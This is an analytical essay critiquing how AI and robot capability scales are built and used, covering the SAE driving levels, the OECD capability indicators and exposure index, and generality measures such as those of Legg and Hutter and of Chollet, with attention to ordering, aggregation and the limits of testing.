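Up to L4, the human column describes a steadily smaller job, but at L5 it describes what the person needs to know. The owner of an L4 robot who handles one problem a month might do less work than the owner of an L5 robot who discusses the cleaning with it every morning. The robot's side changes more at L5, which removes all limits on surroundings and adds lifelong self-improvement. These go well beyond needing less help, since a robot could need no help for ten years because it did the same job in the same room and never learnt anything.

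Current systems are also well below the top of this scale. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes them as limited to conditional autonomy (L3), and found no evidence in the literature of sustained, unattended L4 operation across a broad and explicitly validated domain. Generalisation appears earlier on this scale than on the OECD's robot scale, where it first appears at level 5. The survey credits L3 models with handling new objects, new wordings of an instruction and new layouts. The two scales don't necessarily disagree about robots, because the survey counts modest kinds of generalisation that the OECD's descriptors do not mention at the lower levels.

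*Learning Embodied Intelligence from Physical Simulators and World Models* (Long, Zhao et al., 2025) numbers its levels from IR-L0 to IR-L4, so a 4 is the top of its scale but the second-highest level of the AEI Team's. The scale rates robots on their autonomy, the tasks they can handle, the environments they can adapt to, and their social understanding. Welding robots are at IR-L0 and cleaning robots at IR-L1. A robot that brings water or shows visitors the way when asked is at IR-L2. The example for IR-L3 is a robot that notices from an elderly person's voice and face that their mood has changed, and comforts them or calls for help.

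IR-L4 requires a robot to work in any environment without human intervention, have empathy, adapt to different cultures, and possess "self-evolving ethical reasoning". Taken literally, "any environment" would rule out a household robot that couldn't work on the seabed. That is stricter than SAE's requirement for cars, which covers only conditions a human driver could handle.

The four factors change in different ways at this last step. Autonomy rises from conditional to full, and social ability from emotional intelligence to "advanced social intelligence", so both continue in the same direction. Task handling goes from basic tasks through complex navigation and collaboration to multitasking, and then to innovation. Innovation is a new property, since a robot can cook, clean and answer the door at once without inventing anything. The environmental factor goes from controlled places to predictable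 ones, then to "adaptive learning", which is not a kind of place, and eventually to "universal flexibility".

Long and colleagues also list potential technical requirements for each level. For IR-L4 these include a highly lifelike body with many joints and a control system built on artificial general intelligence. If these were binding, a robot on wheels could fail to qualify despite doing everything else the level describes. Morris and colleagues deliberately avoid this problem by grading what AI can do, not how it does it. Their approach seems better for a scale like Long and colleagues', which is meant partly to guide regulation and safety assessment, because a regulator would want to cover a capable robot whatever it looked like.

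### Doing the work of an organisation

OpenAI's internal roadmap starts at chatbots and ends at organisations. An organisation divides work among its members, keeps going when some of them leave, and is accountable for the results. The top level is therefore a role rather than a higher degree of chatbot ability, and the role is vague because organisations range from chess clubs to airlines.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues consider this roughly equivalent to their level 4. They like that economic value offers a possible measure, but point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. A system may also be able to do a job but never be given it, for legal, ethical or social reasons. Both points apply to organisations too. An AI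 that could run a hospital might not be allowed to, and a rating based on real hospitals would then underestimate it.

A test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes fairly close to this criterion. It gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn the money into $1 million. Morris and colleagues value the test's focus on a complex real-world task but consider it narrow. They also worry that an AI aiming only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

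### Comparing the last steps

The table shows what each scale adds between its second-highest level and its highest. For OpenAI's roadmap, it compares the two ends.

| Scale | Main criterion at the top | What changes | Same property or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International, driving | All conditions | Limits on roads, weather and place disappear | New: conditions don't affect the lower levels |
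| Morris and colleagues, general AI | Rank among people | From the 99th percentile to outperforming everyone | Same, though abilities that no human has may follow |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, generality | Breadth of tasks | From most human cognitive fields to all | Same |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Independence | Oversight disappears, as do limits on circumstances | Both |
| *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, robots | Independence | Open worlds and lifelong self-improvement | Mostly new |
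| Long and colleagues, robots | Independence | Innovation, any environment, self-evolving ethics | Both |
| OpenAI's roadmap | Organisational role | From a chatbot to an organisation | New |

Only the generality scale has a last step that clearly requires more of what the earlier steps required. On the driving scale, a system can stay at level 4, one below the top, for decades without getting any closer to level 5. Airport shuttles that run on their own enclosed tracks have done this, because their surroundings are so simple that they don't need to be able to handle cyclists.

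### Lessons from the driving levels

In SAE International's own example, a level 3 system that drives on open roads, among other traffic and in bad weather, has to meet a much higher technical standard than the airport shuttle, despite its lower level. SAE therefore describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they classify systems without ranking them. A higher level does not imply greater merit, more sophisticated technology or later introduction. SAE also rejects fractional levels, so a manufacturer can't describe a good level 2 system as level 2.5.

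Critics such as Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, along with researchers who study how people work with machines, argue that the numbers hide the conditions of use and make it easy to see the levels as a path of progress. SAE's disclaimer does little to prevent that impression. In the 2018 edition it comes on page 30 of 35, after readers have seen the levels run from 0 to 5 and from "no" automation to "full". A few pages later, SAE lists its improvements to the German scheme, including distinctions "that provide for a step-wise progression through the levels".

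Makers of AI scales have treated levels as steps along a path. Morris and colleagues cite the driving levels as a model because they allowed clear discussion of policy and progress, and named their own paper after the path to AGI. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* presents its levels as a ladder. SAE has a point about technical difficulty, but a reader could reasonably expect numbered levels to describe a progression.

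SAE International tries to prevent the second problem, hidden conditions. Except at level 5, it considers a description accurate only if it gives both the level and the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* adds that the levels describe features in vehicles, not the vehicles themselves. One car might have level 1 cruise control, level 2 motorway assistance, a level 3 system for traffic jams and level 4 valet parking. Calling it a level 4 car would be dangerous if the owner then slept on the motorway, where it has only level 2 assistance.

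Names meant for the top level of a scale evidently get used for lower levels too. SAE avoids "autonomous" because some people use it only for level 5 and others use it for any level, while some American states have defined it to mean roughly level 3 and above. It avoids "self-driving" and "driverless vehicle" for similar reasons. It also objects to calling a slow shuttle in a fenced-off city centre "fully automated", because that term describes level 5.

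Newly Possible uses plainer descriptions based on what people will have to do. For example, a user may need to drive if prompted in order to stay safe, may need to drive if prompted in order to reach the destination, or may never need to drive. The first two are easy to confuse under a single number, but ignoring the prompt could cause a crash in the first case and a long wait by the roadside in the second.

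A single scale from human control to machine control also has the drawback of making the two look like opposites. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whom Morris and colleagues cite, observes that high automation can coexist with high human control. A modern camera, for instance, sets its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph. Morris and colleagues add that people may have good reasons to choose less automation than the technology allows. Even if level 5 cars were everywhere, learners, driving examiners, people who enjoy driving, and anyone caught in weather that stops the sensors from working would still need cars they could drive themselves.

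Robot scales have adopted the driving levels more readily than the rule about conditions. A buyer told that a household robot is L4 would also need to know which rooms, floors, stairs, objects and kinds of interruption it can handle. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* comes close to requiring this information when it calls for L4 operation across an explicitly validated domain, but the robot's label would still say only "L4", without describing the domain.

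## Do the levels form a single order?

A buyer who hears that a robot is at level 4 will probably assume that it can also do everything at levels 1 to 3. The high jump works like this, since anyone who can clear 1.80 metres can clear 1.50. On a cumulative scale like this, you can work out all of a system's results from one number. If a robot is at level 4 in some respects and level 1 in others, the difference is lost when its results are reported as a single level.

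### Cumulative scales

The sociologist Louis Guttman described cumulative scales in 1944. On a perfect Guttman scale, you can work out which tests someone passed from how many they passed. Imagine five household robots each take four tests, one per level: moving a box along a fixed route, carrying it after someone has rearranged the furniture, laying a table alongside a person, and cooking a meal from whatever is in the fridge.

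| Robot | Level 1: fixed route | Level 2: moved furniture | Level 3: laying a table | Level 4: cooking | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| D | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 3 |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 |

Robot D passed three tests, so a perfect scale would predict that it passed levels 1 to 3 and failed level 4. In fact it can cook but can't lay a table with someone else, perhaps because it keeps bumping into them. Two of the 20 predictions are therefore wrong. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is the share that are right:

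1 − 2/20 = 0.90

Researchers usually want a coefficient of at least 0.9, so these tests would just qualify. But the coefficient is high partly because every robot passes level 1 and most pass level 2. Someone who knew only whether most robots passed each test could correctly predict 15 of the 20 results. Some researchers would count robot D as one error instead of two, since changing one result would make its row fit the pattern. That would raise the coefficient to 0.95 with the same test results.

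The tests in the table are in order of difficulty: five robots pass level 1, four pass level 2, three pass level 3 and two pass level 4. Robot D still passes a harder test after failing an easier one. A test that is harder for most robots can be easier for one of them, so the OECD is wrong to infer that AI at a given level can do everything up to that level because its levels are ordered by difficulty.

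The OECD rates the state of the art, so robots like D can exist without contradicting its ratings. At least one of the five robots passes each test, and the field will seem to move up the levels in order as long as some robot can do each of the easier jobs. But people buy one robot at a time, and although other robots can lay the table, someone who buys robot D gets one that can't.

### Six dimensions and one number

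The same problem arises within a level, because each descriptor combines several dimensions. Suppose raters gave a kitchen robot and a reception robot a separate level on each of the six dimensions of the OECD's robot scale. The kitchen robot is good at long, complicated jobs, while the reception robot is good with people.

| | Kitchen robot | Reception robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | 4 | 2 |
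| Abstraction | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 4 |
| Ethical issues | 1 | 3 |
| Environmental complexity | 3 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| **Overall level by weakest dimension** | **1** | **2** |
| **Overall level by median** | **2.5** | **2** |
| **Overall level by best dimension** | **4** | **4** |

The reception robot ranks higher if the weakest dimension sets the overall level, the kitchen robot ranks higher if the median does, and they tie if the best dimension does. If one robot were at least as good as the other on every dimension and better on one, it would rank higher under any sensible rule. Neither robot meets that condition, so their order depends on the rule.

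Each rule suits a different purpose. A safety inspector might prefer to rate a robot by its weakest dimension, because a robot that can follow a recipe but ignores ethical problems could still hurt someone. The same rule would underrate a robot that works alone in an empty kitchen, where few ethical problems come up. The median doesn't reflect how bad the worst dimension is, and it can produce a level of 2.5, which has no descriptor. The best dimension would probably suit marketing, because it gives the highest level.

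The OECD's "most aspects" rule would put both robots at level 2 if each dimension counts as one aspect. The kitchen robot reaches level 3 on only three of the six dimensions.

Real systems can be just as hard to rank. GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o is better at solving social problems, according to the OECD, but unlike AIBO it has no body, so which of them would better suit a lonely person depends on the person.

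The weakest-dimension rule would have moved the OECD's rating for vision from 3 to below the bottom of the scale. A third of vision's component abilities were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, and a few were at level 4 or below level 1.

Another option is to use several dimensions instead of one. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, a working paper written partly at a robotics company, describe factory robots by four numbers between 0 and 1: dexterity, generalisation, reliability, and the ability to combine touch with sight. They object to a single "automation level" because a robot that is 99% reliable but can't handle soft materials has very different economic uses from one that can handle them but fails 10% of the time.

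In Fang and colleagues' model of where companies build factories, robots make local wages less important according to the product of dexterity, reliability and a combined score for the other two abilities. A robot with perfect dexterity and zero reliability therefore has no effect, whereas with an average it would have some. Multiplication makes sense here because the scores are defined as fractions and probabilities, with a real zero. Levels aren't defined this way, so multiplying level 4 by level 3 would give 12, a number with no clear meaning.

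A combined rating can also lose information that helps to predict performance. In a bachelor's thesis, *Metacognition and critical thinking*, Jiang Chen (2024) rated test questions on three demands: how much critical thinking they need, how hard it is to judge whether one knows the answer, and how hard it is to pick out the relevant information. Jiang Chen, who co-wrote the OECD's metacognition scale, then merged the three into one five-level rating to make the results easier to understand.

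GPT-4 rated 180 questions using both versions. The single rating correlated at 0.83 with critical thinking but only 0.58 with judging whether one knows the answer, which is arguably more central to metacognition. The three demands were closely related, and Jiang Chen took this as a reason to merge them. Even so, the three separate ratings predicted language models' performance better than the single one.

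### Order within the OECD's scales

The first three levels of the OECD's creativity scale come closest to a cumulative order. Outputs must be valuable at level 1, also novel at level 2, and also surprising at level 3. AlphaZero's game strategies have all three properties, so its level 3 rating includes the lower levels by definition.

The example tasks don't clearly form a single order. AlphaZero can't substitute an ingredient in a recipe, which is a level 1 task, or write a short story that blends genres, which is a level 2 task. The order also looks odd for humans. Level 3 includes winning a political debate and level 4 includes writing a diary entry that thoughtfully recounts the day, yet many people who could write the diary entry would lose the debate.

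Systems are harder to rank in a single order on problem solving. Language models were at level 3 for understanding everyday language but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. The OECD gave the same split rating to conversational agents that could do basic social reasoning. The planning programs behind the official rating of 2 solve harder kinds of problem, but only after someone states the problem formally, so neither these programs nor language models clearly rank higher.

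The metacognition scale, which grades tasks instead of systems, has examples that are hard to rank. In the level 1 example, a robot cooks vichyssoise. In the level 5 example, an assistant has to find a computer file with a name "referring to an eclipse or similar" and email it to someone called Jason. An ordinary office assistant program might well manage the level 5 task, but it could not physically prepare the soup.

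This comparison is slightly unfair, because the scale is meant to grade only how much a task requires someone to monitor their own thinking, so the cooking itself shouldn't count. But the robot still has to judge whether it can manage the recipe and how long it will take. The assistant has to decide how closely a file name must match and whether it has access to the email system. It isn't obvious that the assistant's self-assessment is harder, let alone four levels harder. The OECD itself criticises existing tests for failing to separate a task's complexity from its metacognitive demands.

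Some descriptors also say what a system can't do. Level 1 robots, for example, "do not interact with humans", so a level 4 robot that helps people doesn't literally fit the level 1 description. The levels are cumulative only if readers count the abilities in each descriptor and ignore the limitations.

Such reversals also appear in expert ratings of AI on an adult numeracy test, which were lower for the easiest questions than for those of medium difficulty. The OECD expects AI's abilities to remain uneven, possibly even in systems with human-level general intelligence, and cites the description of language models' abilities as a "jagged frontier".

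### Adding and averaging levels

Adding AI levels together treats every step as equal, both within a scale and between scales, because there are no tables for converting levels into a common unit. The decathlon has tables that convert the result of each of its ten events into points, and someone had to decide how many centimetres in the high jump are worth a tenth of a second in the sprint.

Under this assumption, the kitchen robot and the reception robot tie, each with a total of 15 and an average of 2.5. Both have one 4. Leaving out the levels they have in common, the kitchen robot has a 3 and a 1, and the reception robot has two 2s. They therefore tie only if the step from 1 to 2 is exactly as large as the step from 2 to 3. If the step from 2 to 3 is larger, the kitchen robot is ahead, and if it is smaller, the reception robot is.

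The level numbers can't settle this because they show only order, and numbering the levels 1, 2, 4, 7 and 20 would keep the same order. After that renumbering, a robot's weakest and best dimensions would still have the same level descriptors, but averaging across its dimensions could change which of two robots ranks higher.

Even with a proper unit of measurement, the size of a step depends on what you want to know. Fang and colleagues consider a production line of 50 stations, all of which must work for the line to complete a cycle. If each station is 99% reliable, about 60% of cycles finish without a failure. At 99.9% the figure is 95%, and at 99.99% it is 99.5%. The last improvement adds much less output than the one before, but it could be the bigger step for staffing, because Fang and colleagues argue that it lets a company handle failures remotely and stop keeping staff on site.

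Researchers sometimes treat levels as evenly spaced. In a thesis, Jiang Chen used metacognition benchmarks that had no level 5 questions, and estimated how often models would succeed at that level by extending a straight line through the results for levels 1 to 4. The estimate will be wrong if the jump to level 5 is much bigger than the others, or smaller.

Averages of this sort are common elsewhere. Universities average grades even though nobody has shown that the step from a C to a B equals the step from a B to an A. Treating the steps as equal usually does little harm when one student has better grades in almost everything, but it matters more when two students have similar averages and different strengths, especially if a small difference in their averages decides a scholarship.

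### The OECD AI exposure measure

The OECD does arithmetic on levels for about 900 occupations in its measure of how exposed they are to AI, released on 26 May 2026. Its AI Capability Gap index compares what each occupation requires with what current AI can do on the nine scales. The OECD interprets a small gap as high potential exposure.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out a method in 2025 for measuring the gap between the level a job needs and the level AI has reached. People who know the jobs would first judge what level each occupation and task in a representative sample needs on each scale. AI tools and statistical methods would then extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET, a large American database of occupations, and to its European counterpart. The last step would be to subtract AI's level from the level the job needs, so a job that needs level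 5 language when AI is at level 3 would have a gap of 2.

The published results cover whole groups of occupations as well as single ones. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
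| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The index appears to add the gaps on the nine scales. AI is at level 2 or 3 on every scale in the OECD's published ratings, so neither the gap on any one scale nor the average gap can be more than 3. A figure of 6.4 is possible only if the index adds the gaps or rescales them. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* also refers to a "total gap index".

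The finding about clerical work depends least on the steps between levels being equal. InvestmentNews reports that billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers score at or near zero. If AI has reached the required level on every scale, there are no missing steps, so their size can't matter. The result could still be wrong if the experts misjudged the jobs or the AI, but changing the spacing of the levels wouldn't affect it. This assumes that the index doesn't let a surplus on one scale cancel out a shortfall on another.

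Office support and social work differ enough that their order would probably stay the same under any plausible spacing of the levels. The order of food preparation and sales is much less certain, because they differ by only 0.1. Sales jobs probably lose more points for social interaction, and kitchen jobs for manipulation, so the two groups could swap places if the step from level 2 to level 3 is slightly harder in manipulation than in social interaction.

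The scales overlap, so adding the gaps also gives extra weight to some abilities. A job that requires a robot to find and lift fragile objects could lose points on vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence for the same difficulty.

The figures are also lower than the level descriptors suggest. In an early OECD example, a teacher adapting lessons to different pupils needs level 5 language, level 5 social interaction and level 4 problem solving. AI is at levels 3, 2 and 2 on these scales, so the gaps total 7 before counting the other six scales. Yet the index for educational instruction as a whole is 5.8.

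Kitchen work has a similar discrepancy. The OECD lists unloading a dishwasher as a typical level 4 manipulation task, and cooking with whatever ingredients are available as a typical level 4 task for robotic intelligence. A job that included both would have a gap of at least 4, compared with 2.5 for food preparation and serving.

These comparisons suggest that the ratings of jobs were more lenient than a direct reading of the descriptors, or that the index weights the gaps in some way. Either choice could affect which jobs look exposed. The comparisons don't prove that the index is wrong, because the OECD described its judgements about teachers as tentative, a single task can be harder than the job as a whole, and the food group includes waiters as well as cooks.

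The total may also be the wrong quantity for questions about full automation. Suppose that one job has a gap of 1 on each of three scales and another has a gap of 3 in social interaction alone, so both total 3. AI could help with nearly all of the second job while a person handled the social interaction, but it couldn't take over either job completely until it had closed every gap. The OECD likewise expects full automation to be possible only where AI has all the required capabilities, and expects AI to collaborate with people where it has some of them.

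Whether the levels are equal steps also matters in the OECD's scenario of future progress. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities advance by one level, exposure will spread to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The OECD chose its levels to mark qualitative breakthroughs, so "one level" is a bigger advance than it sounds, and may take anything from a few months to decades. The OECD's latest published ratings were also 18 months old when the measure came out. If AI had already gained a level on some of the cognitive scales by then, part of the scenario described capabilities it already had.

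Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't predict which workers use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. This finding is about exposure scores in general. The OECD doesn't claim to predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what people want machines to do, as Digital Watch notes.

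### Publishing the profile

A coarse order can still be useful for policy. The OECD considers its indicators too broad for judging specific AI applications but well suited to identifying larger changes in jobs and education. The index is probably good enough for a government planning where to offer retraining, which needs to know that clerical work is much more exposed than social work but not whether sales is 0.1 more exposed than catering.

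The government also needs to know what kind of AI each job is exposed to, and the total doesn't show this. A data entry worker and a warehouse worker could both have low totals, but the data entry worker would be affected mainly by language models and the warehouse worker mainly by robots. The same retraining course probably wouldn't suit both. Publishing the nine gaps beside the total would solve this and let readers who disagree with the weights apply their own. The OECD could also recalculate the index with several plausible spacings of the levels and show which occupations change rank.

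The same applies to the robot scale. The OECD gives AI as a whole nine separate ratings, which form a profile, but it rates robotic intelligence at a single level, 2, instead of rating each of its six dimensions. A hospital choosing between the kitchen robot and the reception robot would learn more from six numbers than from one, and six are still few enough to print on a product label.

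## What would show that a system generalises?

Before you can test whether a robot "generalises across a wide range of tasks and environments", you need a list of tasks and a list of environments. Let p(t, e) be the robot's success rate on task t in environment e. For four jobs in four places, the results fit into a table with 16 cells. These are imaginary results for one robot, in per cent:

| | Test kitchen | Family flat | Care home | Café |
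|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a cup | 98 | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| Wiping a table | 97 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Loading a dishwasher | 96 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| Folding a towel | 95 | 92 | 41 | 8 |

The robot's mean success rate is 85.5%, and its worst cell is 8%. Suppose a rival robot succeeds 80% of the time at every job in every place. The first robot has the better mean, but the rival has the better worst cell. If you count the cells above a threshold, the winner depends on the threshold. At 90%, the first robot passes 14 of the 16 cells and the rival passes none. At 75%, the first robot still passes 14, but the rival passes all 16.

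Some researchers define generalisation by the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of medical images, which vary because hospitals use different imaging techniques and stains. A program learns from a few hospitals' images, and the goal is to minimise its error at whichever hospital has the largest error.

Scoring a system by its worst case lets one very hard addition to the task list determine the result, as Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI*. If someone adds folding towels on a trawler in a gale, both robots' scores probably drop to zero. Majumdar prefers the mean, or the success rate that a system reaches on a stated share of tasks.

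But the mean also depends on the list. Suppose the tester splits the last row into hand towels, bath towels, tea towels and beach towels, and the first robot does as well with each as it did on the original row. Its mean falls to 74%, below the rival's 80%, although neither robot has changed. A care home that wanted help with the laundry might give towels even more weight. Majumdar proves a general version of this result. A system can count as general under one mix of tasks but not another, so a claim of generality that doesn't specify the mix is undefined rather than false.

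Majumdar also concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix of tasks can reverse a verdict, which seems too strong. If the standard lets a system fail on 5% of tasks, the proof works by taking a task the system fails and increasing its share of the mix to more than 5%. That change is small only if the permitted failure rate is low or the system was already failing at close to that rate.

Two systems with the same mean success rate can also fail on different tasks, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, therefore want evaluators to look at how success falls as tasks get harder, instead of just averaging it.

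### Legg and Hutter's weighted sum

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid picking a list of environments by including every environment that a computer could simulate. In each one, an agent receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum over all these environments:

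Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence, so they chose weights under which agents that have it score higher on average.

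The formula separates general systems from narrow ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A very basic program that records which actions tend to bring rewards would score higher.

However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present the formula as a definition, not a test. Any real test would have to use a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) noted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition was "not straightforward".

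The weights also make the score nearly useless for judging household robots. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. A program describing a real kitchen would presumably be much longer than 100 bits, so a robot could fail in every real kitchen and its score would hardly change.

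A more technical objection is that K depends on the programming language, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. The formula was supposed to settle how much weight each environment gets, but the weights depend on which machine is chosen. Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much this matters in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, they construct a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where an agent that behaves differently never gets another reward. On that machine, an agent that always does nothing scores close to the maximum. A suitable machine can also bring AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score in Legg and Hutter's original paper, close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

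*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

### Chollet's learning efficiency

A robot's developers can make it good at folding towels by programming every fold, or by training it on a million examples. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that either method can "buy" skill without giving a system any ability to generalise. Chollet's measure therefore compares the skill a system acquires with the help it had. Leaving out some details, each task contributes:

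skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Both are measured relative to the amount of information in a solution to the task. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution is still missing after accounting for the system's starting state and the simplest behaviour that worked in training. The measure then weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen scope of tasks.

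Suppose two robots both reach a skill of 0.9 on a towel-folding task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.6. The first scores (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or about 1.13, and the second scores (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or about 0.56. The first robot scores twice as high because it needed less experience, although both fold towels equally well.

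If a company trained a robot separately on a thousand chores, the robot would have great breadth, but it would score low on this measure because it had so much help. Developers can't raise the score by programming in the answers either, because whatever they build in counts as part of the robot's starting state.

Chollet also rejects the idea of a universal scale. Human bodies evolved to run on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but they could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is limited in a similar way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore wants to measure AI on tasks that matter to people. This makes his measure more relevant to household robots than Legg and Hutter's, but it makes the scope and task values subjective, as he accepts. His measure also uses the same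 kind of program length as theirs, so in practice it has to be approximated.

A bigger problem for a scale of robot capability is that a robot that leaves the factory already able to do every household job would score poorly because it has nothing left to learn, even though most buyers would be delighted with it. Chollet would reply that skill and intelligence are different. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the measure, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. The OECD's level 5 requires robots both to perform complex tasks and to learn from experience. A tester should therefore report how well a robot does a job and, separately, how much training or help it needed.

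Dhar and colleagues criticise ARC, the set of puzzles Chollet created to put these ideas into practice, on different grounds. They found that language models with higher ARC scores did not reliably do better on LMArena, which measures people's preferences between models, or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. This is a good reason not to use ARC to choose an office assistant, but it is weaker evidence against ARC as a measure of generalisation, because people may prefer a model for unrelated reasons.

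### How much can tests show?

Whichever definition you choose, somebody has to run the robot and count its failures. Suppose it makes 300 independent attempts and never fails. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, provided there are more than 30. They warn that a complication can happen even if a surgeon has never seen it.

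Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of their figures, 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which matches the result from the surgeons' shortcut.

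These limits apply only to the conditions that the tester sampled. If the 300 attempts took place in 10 kitchens, with 30 attempts in each, they are strong evidence about those kitchens and much weaker evidence about others. For a claim about kitchens in general, the sample size is 10. Even if the robot worked perfectly in all 10, it could still fail in as many as 26% of kitchens, at the same level of confidence. If all 10 were in new flats, the result would provide no evidence about how the robot performs in farmhouses.

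The tester's existing knowledge also matters. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, advise statisticians to include what they already know in the estimate instead of relying on a supposedly cautious upper limit. If the three previous models of the robot all dropped wet glasses, 300 successes with dry glasses should not reassure the tester much.

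Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. Ten factors, such as lighting, clutter, floor type and object weight, with five values each, make 9,765,625 (5^10) combinations. Trying each one once, at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. A random sample of 300 covers about 0.003% of them. If the robot succeeds in all 300, it could still fail in up to 1% of the combinations, or almost 98,000.

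A tester could instead start from ordinary conditions and change one factor at a time, which takes only 41 set-ups. But a robot may cope with glass objects and with dim light, and still drop a glass in dim light. There are 720 ways to change two factors at once, and many more ways to change three.

Tests can therefore refute an unlimited claim but can't confirm it. "This robot can do any task anywhere" means that the robot scores high in every cell of a table with endless rows and columns. A single cell where it keeps failing refutes the claim, but however many cells it passes, others always remain untried. The OECD's "wide range" is even harder to test because it has no stated limits. If a robot fails a task, its maker can say the task was outside the range, so tests can't refute the claim either.

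A bounded claim avoids this. For example, a company might claim that its robot can complete 20 listed chores in at least 95% of flats in Leeds, with objects its developers have never handled and after no more than three demonstrations of each chore. If the robot succeeds in all of 60 randomly chosen flats, that supports the claim with about 95% confidence. If it fails in one, the tester needs a larger sample. The claim doesn't cover flats outside Leeds, but a buyer in Leeds knows what it means.

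Researchers have proposed other kinds of limit. Fang and colleagues define their generalisation score for factory robots as the chance of success on a new variant of a task after at most a set number of demonstrations. They would also need to specify what counts as a variant. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define generality as comprehensive performance up to a certain level of difficulty. They treat it as separate from capability, so a robot that can do every easy chore and no hard ones is very general but not very capable. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) measures generalisation in small artificial worlds, where difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the tester holds back from training. This makes generalisation measurable, but the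 paper describes its hardest level as only a small step towards broad generalisation.

### What counts as new?

A robot can generalise to new objects and still fail in a new kitchen. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts with a basic task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and classifies changes to it by whether they affect what the robot sees, the wording of its instructions or the movements it must make. The table applies this approach to five kinds of novelty.

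| What is new | Example | What changes for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A courgette instead of a carrot | Appearance, wording and movement |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" | Wording |
| Task | Rotating the carrot on the spot | Wording and movement |
| Place | A cluttered kitchen with a higher worktop | Appearance and movement |
| Body | A different gripper | Appearance and movement |

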